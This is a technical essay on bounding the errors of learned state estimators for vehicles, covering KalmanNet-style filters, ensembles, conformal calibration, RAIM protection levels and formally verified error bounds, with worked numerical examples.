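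A corrected gain needs a new covariance formula. The filter adds ΔK S ΔKᵀ to the covariance it would otherwise report, where ΔK is the correction and S is the innovation covariance. In the one-dimensional example, raising the gain by 0.1 adds 0.1² × 9 = 0.09, which increases the reported variance from 2 to 2.09. This is exactly the right variance if the gain is always 0.1 too high.

Ko and Shafieezadeh point out that the covariance formula isn't exact for their own filter. It treats the correction as a fixed number, but the network computes the correction from the innovation. They call the result a plug-in approximation. It is worst after surprising readings, which is when a monitor most needs a reliable covariance. Suppose the network lowers the gain by 0.2 after a healthy sensor produces an innovation of 9 metres. The estimate is then 1.8 metres from the Kalman filter's, and the mean squared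 error is 2 + 1.8² = 5.2. The formula gives 2 + 0.2² × 9 = 2.4, because it uses the typical squared innovation, 9, when the actual one was 81. Training may compensate for some of this, since the loss compares the reported variances with the real errors, but it checks each variance separately and does not check the correlations between errors.

The best evidence for the design comes from real flights. Ko and Shafieezadeh used eleven indoor flights from a public drone-racing collection, each about 27 seconds long. They trained on ten flights and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each flight had been the test flight once. The filters estimated position and velocity from inertial data alone. The NEES values in the table are divided by the number of state variables, so the ideal value is 1.

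| Filter | Mean NEES | Coverage of 95% region | Coverage of 99% region | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscented Kalman filter | 20.3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.55 m |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | 3.3 | 53.9% | 63.5% | 0.48 m |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 1.8 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 0.43 m |

The classical filter's 2.8% is little evidence about classical filters in general. Its noise settings were fixed at nominal values, and its "measured" velocity came from integrating the same accelerometer signal it already used for its predictions. The errors in the two are therefore correlated, but the filter's equations assume they are not. An engineer who knew this would have chosen much larger noise covariances.

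Unscented KalmanNet reports figures that are impressive for real data but still overconfident. Its 99% region should miss the true state once in 100 steps, but it misses nearly four times as often. This kind of error tends to get worse further into the tails, because a short training set contains few of the rare large errors. The covariance is therefore not a sound basis for a one-in-ten-million region.

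The limits on the corrections seem to help against bad readings. In a simulated radar test, one reading in ten carried an extra error of at least 70 metres in range and 3 degrees in bearing, plus random scatter. KalmanNet was trained on data with the same kind of faults but still followed the faulty readings. Its position error on the faulty steps was 355 metres, the same as that of the raw radar. The unscented filter was off by 115 metres on those steps and Unscented KalmanNet by 93. On clean steps, KalmanNet was off by 53 metres and Unscented KalmanNet by 74, so KalmanNet would have ranked higher in a benchmark without faults.

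### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points or with different random changes. Their outputs should agree where the training data determine the answer but may scatter elsewhere, so scatter serves as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Singh and Alexis (2025), in *DeepVL*, used eight small networks to estimate the velocity of an underwater robot from its inertial sensors, motor commands and battery voltage. Each network outputs a velocity and a variance. The ensemble's estimate is the average velocity, and its variance is

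average of the members' variances + variance of the members' estimates.

Three members that put the vehicle on the line at 39, 41 and 43 metres, each with a variance of 2, give an estimate of 41 metres and a variance of 2 + 2.7 = 4.7. An extended Kalman filter then treats the average velocity as a sensor reading with this variance. In the Trondheim Fjord and a laboratory pool, the robot's position error stayed below 4% of the distance travelled with all cameras switched out of the estimate. (The reference was a second estimate, from four cameras, so any error that the two shared would not show up.)

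*Bayesian KalmanNet* forms its ensemble by running one network several times with random parts switched off. It reports only the scatter between the resulting estimates, without the members' own variances, and states that there is no general guarantee that the members are unbiased. If every member starts from the same prediction and the innovation happens to be zero, they all produce the same estimate, however different their gains, and the reported variance is zero even though that estimate may be wrong.

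The greater weakness of ensembles for sensor faults is that all the members receive the same readings. Suppose each member in the line example uses a different constant gain between 0.2 and 0.5, and the sensor develops its 6-metre bias. The members drift towards the biased position at different speeds, so they disagree more than usual for a few steps. Then they all settle 6 metres from the truth, and their disagreement returns to normal. Disagreement between networks can reveal an unusual input, but the networks still agree when a false input is plausible.

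The covariance also has to suit the filter that uses it. *ALIVE-LIO* (2026) feeds a learned velocity into a filter for lidar and inertial data. Its network doesn't receive the filter's velocity or uncertainty, so it can't detect when its output deviates from a better estimate. A hand-set rule rescales the network's covariance before use, but *ALIVE-LIO* acknowledges that the filter may still give the learned velocity too much weight. By contrast, one network in *VeloBins* (2026), which tests on drones, predicted velocity accurately but overstated its uncertainty, so the filter gave its predictions little weight. In the best *VeloBins* variant, 73% of NEES values fell within the range that should hold 95% of them, compared with 61% for a conventional network.

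### Calibrating on recorded trips

None of these designs comes with a guarantee about coverage. *Conformal prediction* supplies one without any assumption about the shape of the errors. It leaves the estimator as it is and resizes the region around the estimate, using recorded trips on which the true state is known. Weisman and colleagues apply it to filters of the Kalman type. For the vehicle on a line and an accepted miss rate α, the simplest version works like this:

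1. Run the finished filter on n recorded trips that played no part in its training. At a chosen step, compute the score e²/P for each trip.
2. Sort the n scores and take the one in place k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it q.
3. In operation, report the interval x̂ ± √(qP) at that step.

The proof assumes that the calibration trips and the new trip are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. Nobody can compute the new trip's score, but it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The interval misses the vehicle only if the new score ranks above place k, which has probability at most 1 − k/(n + 1), and this is no more than α. With 19 trips and α = 5%, k is 19, so q is the largest calibration score, and the new score exceeds it with a probability of 1 in 20.

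If the filter on the line reports a variance of 2 when the real one is 8, the scores are four times too large. With plenty of trips, q is then about 15.4 instead of the 3.84 that a Gaussian distribution would give, and the interval grows from ±2.8 to ±5.5 metres. This is the correct width, and getting it doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the filter. The proof doesn't use the filter's equations, so it also holds for KalmanNet or for a network with no filter inside. The weights only have to be fixed before calibration, so the scores must be recomputed after any retraining.

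This guarantee covers one step at a time. On a trip of 100 steps, an interval with a 5% miss rate misses five times on average. To cover a whole trip, Weisman and colleagues give each calibration trip a single score, the largest of its step scores, and choose q from these trip scores. By the same ranking argument, the region then contains the true state at every step of a new trip with a probability of at least 95%. The steps within a trip can depend on one another in any way, since only the trips have to be exchangeable.

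They tested both versions in simulation with a target of 5%. The table gives the per-step results for a state that is a single number, averaged over 200 random splits of the data into calibration and test trips. In the nonlinear cases, the sensor measured the square of the state. In the last row, the filter also used the wrong equation for the motion.

| Case | Misses, uncorrected | Misses, calibrated | Width, uncorrected = 1 |
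|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian | 4.96% | 4.92% | 1.01 |
| Nonlinear | 15.81% | 5.03% | 1.35 |
| Nonlinear, wrong motion model | 90.75% | 4.91% | 3.13 |

The filter's 95% intervals initially missed the true state nine times out of ten. They later missed it about one time in twenty, but were three times as wide. The state estimates did not become more accurate, so a controller that could not tolerate the error still can't, but it now receives a usable measure of its size.

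Much of the extra width came from the shape of the region. Weisman and colleagues also trained a network to predict lopsided intervals from the filter's output, then calibrated them. Their widths were 0.81 and 1.30 in the two nonlinear cases, so in the first they were narrower than the uncorrected intervals and missed a third as often. The difference was larger for the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, where the uncorrected filter missed 42% of the time. Calibrating the filter's ellipsoids multiplied their volume by 7 for single steps and by 21 for whole trajectories. With a learned shape, the factors were only about 2 and 6. A poor learned shape can make the region large, but it can't invalidate the guarantee, because the calibration comes afterwards.

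### How many trips it takes

The place k can't be higher than n, since there is no score beyond the largest. From (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n it follows that

n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

A 5% miss rate for whole trajectories therefore needs at least 19 calibration trajectories. A rate of one in 1,000 needs 999, and one in ten million, the figure in the illustrative claim, needs 9,999,999. With fewer, the only region that satisfies the theorem is the whole line. (A cruder way to cover a trip of T steps is to calibrate each step for a miss rate of α/T. This takes at least T/α − 1 trips, which is 1,999 for 100 steps and 5%.)

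Ten million trips of 100 seconds each would add up to about 32 years of driving or flying, all of it with a reference system accurate enough to supply the true position. Testing has the same obstacle, and conformal prediction doesn't remove it. An engineer could calibrate on simulated trips, which are easier to produce, but then the real trip has to be exchangeable with the simulated ones. The simulations of Schiaparelli's descent left out the motion that led to the crash, so a region calibrated on them would not have accounted for that motion.

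The minimum number also gives a less reliable result than it seems to, because the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 19 independent trips, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that all the scores are low enough that the region misses more than 10% of the time. The engineer can't tell from the 19 scores whether this has happened. With several hundred trips, it is unlikely.

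### A fault that the calibration trips lack

The theorem depends on exchangeability, which a new sensor fault breaks. If all the calibration trips had healthy sensors, q on the line is about 3.84 and the interval is ±2.8 metres. When the 6-metre bias arrives, the interval contains the vehicle about 1% of the time, the same as without calibration, because the scores of the healthy trips contain no information about the bias. Weisman and colleagues list changed operating conditions as an open problem for their method, along with trips that last longer than the recorded ones. Trip length matters for a drift because the error keeps growing, so a region calibrated on the first 20 steps gives no guarantee at the hundredth.

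Some conformal methods adapt to changing data by widening the region after a miss and narrowing it a little after a hit, so that the long-run miss rate settles near the target. An electricity demand forecaster can use these methods because the true demand is known the next day. Weisman and colleagues observe that a state estimator can't, because the true state stays hidden even after the estimate is made.

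If the region were checked against the next sensor reading instead, the interval on the line would widen for a few steps after the bias starts, then narrow again as the innovations shrink, even with the vehicle 6 metres from its estimated position. The correction would need another source of position that the fault doesn't affect, and a vehicle that has one can use it directly.

### Calibrating for each fault

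Adding a few faulty trips to fault-free calibration data is not enough to make the interval reliable during a fault, which is the case the certificate is about. Suppose 1% of the calibration trips have the 6-metre bias, and that this is also the true share in operation. Exchangeability holds again, and the interval has its promised 95% coverage on average. But at ±2.9 metres it is hardly wider than before, and it contains the vehicle 96% of the time when the sensor is healthy and only 1.4% of the time when it is biased.

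So each kind of fault needs its own calibration. An engineer collects trips with the 6-metre bias, ranks their scores separately and gets a second value of q, about 35. The interval for this fault is ±8.3 metres, and it contains the vehicle 95% of the time while the bias lasts. Certifying a miss rate of one in ten million for each of the six faults in the first section's table would take about 60 million trips. Real faults are rare, so nearly all of these trips would be healthy recordings with an artificial fault added, and the guarantee would hold for the artificial faults.

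"Bias" also includes faults of different sizes. If the calibration trips have biases spread evenly between 0 and 6 metres, an interval of ±6.6 metres covers 95% of them overall, but coverage is higher for small biases and only about 68% for a bias of 6 metres. Splitting the range into narrower classes reduces this effect, but each class needs its own calibration trips. No division helps against spoofing, because an attacker can look for the class with the worst coverage and stay in it.

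With separate calibrations, the vehicle also has to choose between them in operation. To use the ±8.3-metre interval, it has to detect that its sensor is biased, but the innovation test misses this bias throughout the first five steps in about 78% of cases. If the vehicle uses the healthy interval whenever there is no alarm, it will usually use the wrong one during those steps. The safe choice is to always report the widest interval. This interval holds for both a healthy sensor and the 6-metre bias without any diagnosis, but it is three times as wide as necessary on every trip without a fault.

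## Protection levels: error bounds that allow for undetected faults

Always reporting the widest interval protects a vehicle from an undetected fault only if an engineer knows in advance how wide the interval must be. A satellite navigation receiver can instead calculate the width during operation. It takes more measurements than it needs, checks whether they agree, and calculates how large an error could remain even when they agree.

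### Integrity risk, alert limit and protection level

The *alert limit* is the largest estimation error that an operation can tolerate, such as the 30 metres in the example claim for the vehicle on a line. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning. Because the true error is unknown during operation, a monitor computes a *protection level*, an error bound that holds at a stated integrity risk even if faults of the assumed kinds go undetected.

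In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) give the rule for using a protection level. The vehicle can rely on the estimate while the protection level is below the alert limit. If the protection level exceeds that limit, the system counts as unavailable and another instrument has to take over, even if the estimate is accurate.

A protection level, like a confidence region, is a distance around the estimate with a probability attached. But a confidence region computed from a covariance or by conformal calibration covers only errors like those in the model or the calibration data. To cover faults as well, an engineer has to supply *fault hypotheses*, which are assumptions about which measurements are faulty, and a probability for each. The engineer also sets the threshold of a detection test and divides the permitted risk among the hypotheses.

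### Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring

The standard method is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a satellite receiver checks its own measurements. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes its two functions as detecting a satellite failure and calculating the largest errors that the detection test is not expected to catch. Early versions of RAIM assumed at most one faulty satellite at a time.

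Suppose the vehicle on a line carries three independent position sensors instead of one, each with the usual noise variance of 6. It estimates its position from a single set of readings, without a prediction. The best estimate is the average of the readings, which has a variance of 2. Readings of 38, 41 and 44 metres give an estimate of 41 metres.

The *residual* is the list of differences between the readings and the values the estimate implies, each divided by the sensor's standard deviation. Here the differences are −3, 0 and 3 metres, and the residual's length is 1.7. If the third sensor reads 62 instead of 44, the estimate moves to 47 and the length rises to 7.5.

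Without a fault, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each spare measurement. Three readings of one unknown include two spare measurements, so there are two degrees of freedom. If the engineer accepts one false alarm in 100,000 tests, the alarm threshold for the length is 4.8, so the length of 62 triggers the alarm.

For any number of sensors and unknowns, the measurements follow

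z = Hx + v + f,

where z holds the readings divided by their standard deviations, H maps the state x to those readings, v is noise with variance 1, and f is the fault. The least-squares estimate splits the fault in two. Any part that a change in the state could also have produced goes into the estimate and leaves no trace in the residual. Only the rest makes the residual longer.

On the line, a fault of b metres in one sensor moves the average by b/3 metres and, ignoring noise, gives the residual a length of b/3. The ratio of the shift to the residual's length is the *slope* g of the fault, here 1 metre. A fault with a steep slope is dangerous because it causes a large error in the estimate but only a small residual. When several faults are possible, RAIM uses the one with the steepest slope.

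A larger fault does more harm but is easier to detect, so the monitor must use the fault size at which detection becomes reliable enough. Suppose the allowed integrity risk is 1 in 100,000, split equally between noise and faults, and each sensor has a fault probability of 1 in 10,000. The probability that one of the three sensors is faulty is then 3 in 10,000, so the test may miss the fault one time in 60. A fault of 20.5 metres is missed at exactly this rate. It contributes a length λ of 6.8 to the residual and moves the estimate by 6.8 metres.

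Larger faults escape detection less often than one time in 60, and smaller ones move the estimate less. The protection level adds an allowance for ordinary noise, k standard deviations of the estimate:

PL = gλ + kσ = 1 × 6.8 + 4.57 × 1.41 = 13.3 metres.

The 6-metre bias from earlier sections would move this estimate by 2 metres. The test would nearly always miss the bias, but the bound already covers the resulting error. The test can detect a slow drift that the innovation test can miss, because it compares the sensors with each other rather than with a prediction that has followed the drift. Once one sensor has drifted 20.5 metres, the test detects the drift 98% of the time.

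### The same readings, four different bounds

The bound of 13.3 metres assumes that only one sensor fails at a time. Other assumptions give very different bounds for the same readings and estimate.

| Faults assumed possible | Protection level |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 m |
| One sensor at a time | 13.3 m |
| Up to two sensors at once | 20.1 m |
| All three at once | Infinite |

If two of the three sensors are wrong by the same amount, the correct one looks like the outlier. The residual still shows a disagreement, but the slope doubles. If all three are wrong by the same amount, the estimate shifts by that amount and the residual does not change. A large enough common error can therefore exceed any finite bound without triggering an alarm. As Bruvik and colleagues point out, this makes the protection level infinite unless someone restricts the possible faults.

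Fault hypotheses that the monitor leaves out still count toward the permitted risk. For the illustrative permitted risk of one in ten million, the bound on the line is 16.2 metres if the monitor covers only single faults. The chance that two or more sensors fail together is 3 in 100 million, which is 30% of the permitted risk. If each sensor failed twice as often, this chance would exceed the permitted risk and no finite bound would exist.

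### A test on the road

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons*, computed protection levels for two drives in Hong Kong. Their estimator combines satellite and inertial measurements. For each fault hypothesis, the monitor calculates how far the estimated position would move without the satellites assumed to be faulty, rather than examining one overall residual.

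One test added 30 metres to one satellite's measured distance and subtracted 30 metres from another's. The shift was 97% of the alarm threshold, so the fault went undetected. The horizontal error was 9.6 metres, within the protection level of 14.1 metres.

The protection level also bounded the error at every other moment when the monitor issued one, 2,551 in all over the two fault-free drives. The horizontal error once reached 56 metres among the tall buildings of the second drive, but the protection level was even larger. Because it exceeded the alert limit of 15 metres, the monitor withdrew the position from use.

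The tradeoff was lower availability, which Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) define in *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* as the share of time in which a system is operational and can provide a position. By that measure, availability on the second drive was 84.5%, but the horizontal protection level was below the alert limit only 20.8% of the time.

The 2,551 successes are too few to confirm that the failure probability is within the one-in-ten-million budget that Hu and colleagues used. If the moments were independent, the successes would imply only that this probability is below about 0.1%. They were not independent, because the errors changed slowly from one second to the next. Hu and colleagues describe their results as a consistency check, not validation. Their hypotheses also cover only faults in the distances measured in the current second, not faults that entered the estimate earlier.

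### Runway corners in place of satellites

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the detection half of RAIM to a neural network. The network locates *keypoints*, the four corners of a runway, in an image from an aircraft's camera. For each corner, it produces a heat map and takes the average position weighted by heat, so a map with two equally hot spots would put the corner between them. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate.

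The true positions of the corners are known, so a solver can search for the aircraft's *pose*, meaning its position and attitude, that would make the corners appear closest to where the network found them. The residual is the difference between the corners the network found and the true corners projected into the image from that pose. Four corners supply eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements, as in the line example.

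Valentin and colleagues used 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public collection of runway images. The network's predicted runway corners were off by 0.8 pixels on average, and the squared residuals closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution. They then altered the network's output as if it had misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The altered residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no pose makes a runway of the known length look so much shorter.

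A test with a single, large fault size shows little about the faults that go undetected. Bruvik and colleagues supplied the missing bound on the error that an undetected keypoint fault can cause. They simulated a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with 1 pixel of noise in each coordinate. The integrity risk, false-alarm rate and fault probability per keypoint were the same as in the three-sensor example. The table gives the protection level along the direction of approach.

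| Distance to runway | Keypoints | Unknowns | Along-track protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4 | Position and attitude | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | Position and attitude | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | Position and attitude | Below 26 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Position and attitude | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Position only | Below 140 m |

With the 30-metre alert limit used for the vehicle on a line, only the case with 30 keypoints would count as available. The sideways and height bounds are much tighter. At 2 kilometres, with the attitude supplied, the sideways bound is about 2.5 metres and the height bound is about 6 metres.

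Distance along the approach is hard to measure because a change in distance alters the image in much the same way as a small tilt of the camera. At 1 kilometre, flying one metre forward moves the near corners by about 1.1 pixels, and so does pitching the camera by less than a hundredth of a degree. Supplying the attitude from another instrument removes this ambiguity and gives a smaller bound, but that bound is calculated as if the attitude were exact. An attitude error of 0.1 degrees shifts every keypoint by about 13 pixels, while the assumed noise is one pixel.

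Adding keypoints shrinks both parts of the bound. The noise part falls as the inverse square root of the number of keypoints, as it does for any average. The fault part falls faster, roughly as the number to the power of −3/4, because each keypoint has less influence on the estimate.

They also let the monitor cover more faults. A hypothesis is usable only if the good keypoints alone determine the pose, so with four corners the monitor can allow for one faulty corner but not two. The misplaced runway end in the earlier test moved two corners. That fault showed up in the residual, but other two-corner faults would not, and the four-corner bound does not cover them.

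### Numbers that nobody has measured

In the simulation, Bruvik and colleagues calculated where the corners would appear and added random noise, without using a network or images. They assumed the fault probability of 1 in 10,000 per keypoint. They say no calibrated fault model exists for keypoint networks, whereas satellite operators have years of monitoring data.

A higher fault rate can raise the bound only slightly, or it can make the bound disappear abruptly. On the line, a rate ten times higher raises the bound only from 13.3 to 14.3 metres. But with 20 keypoints and a monitor that covers only single faults, there is no bound once the rate reaches about 2.3 in 10,000, little more than twice the assumed rate, because the chance of two or more faults then uses up the whole risk budget. Covering pairs of faults raises that limit to about 2 in 1,000 but makes the bound larger.

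An engineer could at least measure the rate. About 30,000 independent predictions without a fault would support a rate below 1 in 10,000, while testing the illustrative claim directly would take 30 million steps. The method is attractive for certification because it builds a claim about very rare errors from faults that are common enough to count. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of separate faults, so it works only if the faults are independent.

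The bound also depends on the Gaussian noise model. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest raising its standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, ordinary noise would exceed its allowance in the bound nearly thirty times as often as intended. Their 1,261 images are enough to check the error distribution down to probabilities of about 0.2%, but the noise allowance relies on probabilities of a few in a million.

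Some satellite methods already relax this assumption. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) computes protection levels for simultaneous faults with non-Gaussian errors. Hu and colleagues allow the measured distance to each satellite a constant bias of up to 2 metres even without a fault. A designer could do the same for keypoints, given enough data on a network's rare large errors.

The formula also approximates the camera geometry as linear near the estimate. With a bound of 700 metres at an estimated distance of 2 kilometres, the aircraft could be as close as 1.3 kilometres. At that distance and the same height, a metre of forward movement shifts the near corners 2.4 times as far in the image as at 2 kilometres. The formula uses one value of this shift for the whole range, so its bounds become less reliable as they get larger.

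The budget also applies to each image separately. A one-minute approach at 30 images a second has 1,800 images, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 per image could add up to 1.8%. The real figure is probably lower because successive images share many of their errors, but an operator would need a figure for the whole approach.

Bruvik and colleagues plan to use LARD for tests on real images and to estimate the fault rate from a network's failures. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that LARD is mostly synthetic and consists of single images instead of continuous approaches. It also points out that testers cannot freely introduce bad visibility and rare failures in flight. The paper's system simulates whole approaches with controllable faults and records the exact error of each visual measurement. The system does not compute protection levels, but it could supply error statistics for each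 condition, provided real conditions match the simulated ones.

### One cause, every keypoint

Each navigation satellite has its own clock and transmitter, so a failure in one seldom affects another. But the keypoints all come from the same image, lens and network, so one fault can affect many of them. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets weaker as the pixel errors become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, a wrong pose can fit the keypoints exactly, and the test cannot detect the fault.

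Choosing the wrong runway would have this effect. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, and the network marks the corners of the wrong one. All four corners fit an aircraft position that is off by the distance between the runways, so the residual is normal and the protection level stays small. A working system usually needs an earlier step that crops the runway from the full image. Valentin and colleagues simulated this step with crops that always contained the right runway.

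Fog and glare could also affect many keypoints at once, although neither runway study reports testing either. If the network outputs larger standard deviations in response, the protection level grows in proportion and the system becomes unavailable, which is harmless. The danger is that the standard deviations stay small when the keypoints are wrong. For example, if fog hides the far end of the runway, a network trained on clear images might place both far corners where the visible part stops.

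If the corners fail independently, all four fail together with probability 1 in 10¹⁶. If just one corner fault in ten came from a cause that affects all four, that probability would be 1 in 100,000, which is the entire integrity budget. Such causes are much more likely in fog, so an average over all weather would understate the danger on a foggy day.

Adding keypoints doesn't solve this. A point partway along a plain runway edge has nothing to mark it, so a network would have to infer its position from the corners and markings nearby, and its error would be correlated with theirs. The average of twenty independent sensors on the line would have a variance of 0.3, but with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the variance would be 3.15. The residual would also get shorter, because the shared part of the errors cancels when the readings are compared. The readings would therefore agree more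 closely than usual, even though the standard deviation of the estimate would be about three times as large.

Satellite navigation also has common-cause faults, such as a wrong correction that affects every satellite in a constellation. Hu and colleagues treat a constellation-wide fault as a separate hypothesis and give it a probability of 1 in 10,000, ten times that of a single-satellite fault. They can still compute a bound because satellites from other constellations remain. For a single camera, the hypothesis that every keypoint is wrong leaves no measurements, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound would need another source of position. A second camera would not be independent enough, because the same fog would affect both.

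### Protection levels learned from data

Another approach is to train a network to estimate the position error. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) does this for a car with a camera and a stored lidar map. The method picks 24 positions around the estimated position and renders the map from each. A network compares each rendered view with the camera image and estimates how far that position is from the true one. The 24 estimates and their variances form a probability distribution of the error, and its tails give the protection level.

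On recorded drives in Germany, with the integrity risk set at 1%, the bounds contained the error about 99% of the time. Bounds from the network's own variance failed in 5% of cases in both the sideways and forward directions, so the extra comparisons helped. But false alarms were frequent, at a reported rate of 0.47 in the sideways direction. When Gupta and Gao set the integrity risk below 1%, either the failure rate did not fall to match, or the bounds and the false alarm rate increased sharply.

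The method's 1% risk is a thousand times the risk in the runway study, and the method has no fault hypotheses. All 24 comparisons use the same camera image, so a fault in that image can corrupt them all at once. By the definitions used here, the result is closer to a confidence region than to a protection level. However, the method applies to estimators whose errors are too complicated to trace to individual measurements.

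### Estimators with nothing to compare

RAIM needs more measurements than unknowns, but a network that maps an image directly to a pose outputs only six numbers for six unknowns. Any output therefore fits some pose perfectly, and the residual is always zero. Learned odometry and virtual sensors have the same problem when they are the only source for the quantity they estimate. An ensemble does not help, because its members share the same sensor readings.

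A filter with a learned gain, such as KalmanNet, still computes innovations, but a fault does not shift its estimate in proportion to the fault's size. The slope g then has no fixed value, so the protection level formula does not apply.

The raw inputs may still have some redundancy. The four beams of a Doppler velocity log, for instance, leave one spare measurement, so a monitor could run the residual test on the beams and compute a protection level for the ordinary least-squares velocity. If the network's velocity differs from the least-squares velocity by 0.1 metres per second, the network's error is at most the protection level plus 0.1, at the same integrity risk. The monitor cannot compute this bound when a beam is missing, because no spare measurement remains, and missing beams are the main reason for using the network.

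## Proving error bounds on a neural network estimator

When a network maps a camera image directly to a position, a monitor has no redundant measurements to compare. An engineer can still try to prove, before the vehicle moves, that the network's error never exceeds a fixed value. This *verified error bound* needs no statistics and covers inputs that no tester would think of, but it holds only for the states and sensor readings included in the proof.

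### The property to prove

Let S be a region of states. For each state x in S, let G(x) be the set of all readings that the sensors could deliver there, including readings from sensors with the faults that the certificate is meant to cover. A learned estimator f has a verified error bound ε if

|f(z) − x| ≤ ε for every x in S and every z in G(x).

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a different property, *robustness*, which means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. A network that always estimates the vehicle's position as 40 metres is robust, but its error is 60 metres when the vehicle is at 100 metres. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a robustness proof has a correct answer to compare with only at the hand-labelled input at the centre of each neighbourhood of inputs.

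A robustness proof can still give an error bound at such a labelled input. If the estimate there is 2 metres off, and no allowed disturbance of the reading moves the estimate by more than 3 metres, the error is at most 5 metres. But this bound holds only at the recorded positions, and a vehicle spends nearly all its time between them.

### Bounds through two neurons

Most verified networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero. Suppose the vehicle on a line travels along a 100-metre track, with sensor noise that never exceeds 8 metres. A network with two neurons estimates its position from a single reading z:

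h₁ = max(0, z), h₂ = max(0, z − 100), estimate = h₁ − h₂.

This returns the reading itself, cut off at the ends of the track. To find what the network can output when the vehicle is between 90 and 100 metres, a verifier can pass ranges through it instead of single numbers:

1. The reading z is between 82 and 108.
2. So h₁ is between 82 and 108.
3. The sum z − 100 is between −18 and 8, so h₂ is between 0 and 8.
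4. The estimate is between 82 − 8 = 74 and 108 − 0 = 108.

The result is correct but too wide, since the network only outputs values between 82 and 100. For the estimate to be 74, the reading would have to be both 82, to make h₁ small, and 108, to make h₂ large.

The verifier can remove the slack by splitting the range of readings at 100, where the second neuron switches on. For readings up to 100, h₂ is zero and the estimate equals z, so it lies between 82 and 100. Above 100, the estimate is z − (z − 100), which is always 100. This only works if the verifier keeps the formula in terms of z, because bounding h₁ and h₂ separately would lose the cancellation.

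Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so 32 such neurons can produce up to 4.3 billion cases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that verification is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, so no known method is always fast. The best current verifiers combine case splitting with linear bounds, which can settle many cases at once.

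### From output ranges to errors

The verifier turns the range of outputs into an error bound by comparing it with the vehicle's possible positions. If the vehicle is between 90 and 100 metres along the track and the estimate is between 82 and 100, the largest possible difference is 18 metres. The true worst-case error is only 8 metres, and the other 10 come from the width of the position interval, because the calculation pairs a vehicle at one end with an estimate that only a vehicle at the other end could cause. Dividing the track into a hundred 1-metre tiles and treating each separately lowers the bound to 9 metres everywhere.

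A sensor fault changes only the set of readings. The table gives the bound for the same network and the same 1-metre tiles.

| Fault included in the proof | Largest error of a reading | Verified error bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 m | 9 m |
| Bias of up to 6 m | 14 m | 15 m |
| Noise limit doubled | 16 m | 17 m |
| Drift of up to 20 m | 28 m | 29 m |
| Frozen for five steps, at up to 10 m per step | 58 m | 59 m |
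| Spoofing | No limit | 100 m |

The last bound is true but useless because it equals the length of the track. Sensor dropout is missing because this network can't produce an estimate without a reading.

Yang and Rinard introduced this tiling method, called Tiler. In their example, a camera sits at a fixed height above an idealised road, and a network estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a 32 × 32 pixel image. The network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, with several thousand neurons in all. For each tile of offsets and angles, they calculated the range of brightness each pixel could take, then used a solver to find the range of the network's outputs.

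The proof used 960,000 tiles and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. At the scale the paper suggests, the offset varied by 2 metres either side of the centreline. The error bounds were 63 centimetres for the offset and 7.1 degrees for the angle. In 99% of the state space, the bound on the offset error was below 13 centimetres.

A bound of 63 centimetres is poor for a road 5 metres wide, but most of it came from the network's own errors, which reached 46 centimetres on the images Yang and Rinard sampled. The tiles with large bounds were mostly those where the network was inaccurate, so the proof also showed where the network needed more training.

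The method scales badly with the number of state variables. Adding one variable, divided into 1,000 steps, would multiply the 15 hours by 1,000, to about 20 months. A full aircraft pose has four more variables than the road camera's state.

### A virtual sensor with proved bounds

Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, studied a smaller network that estimates how much fuel an engine has injected from a series of readings by one sensor and a single reading by another. The network has only 32 hidden neurons because it must fit in an engine controller. Based on measured noise, they allowed every reading of the first sensor to be off by 1% of its range and the reading of the second by 0.1%.

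The table compares ordinary training with training on randomly disturbed readings and with robust training, which minimises a provable bound on the squared error. It shows the mean relative error on 1,000 test examples.

| Training | Undisturbed readings | Random noise | Worst noise found | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| Random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% |
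| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% |

Random noise barely affects the ordinary network, but the worst noise of the same size multiplies its error by almost seven, so a test with random noise would have missed the problem. A sensor fault such as a bias or a slow drift pushes all the readings in the same direction, which makes it less random than noise, though it isn't chosen to maximise the error. The proof covers any such fault that stays within the 1%.

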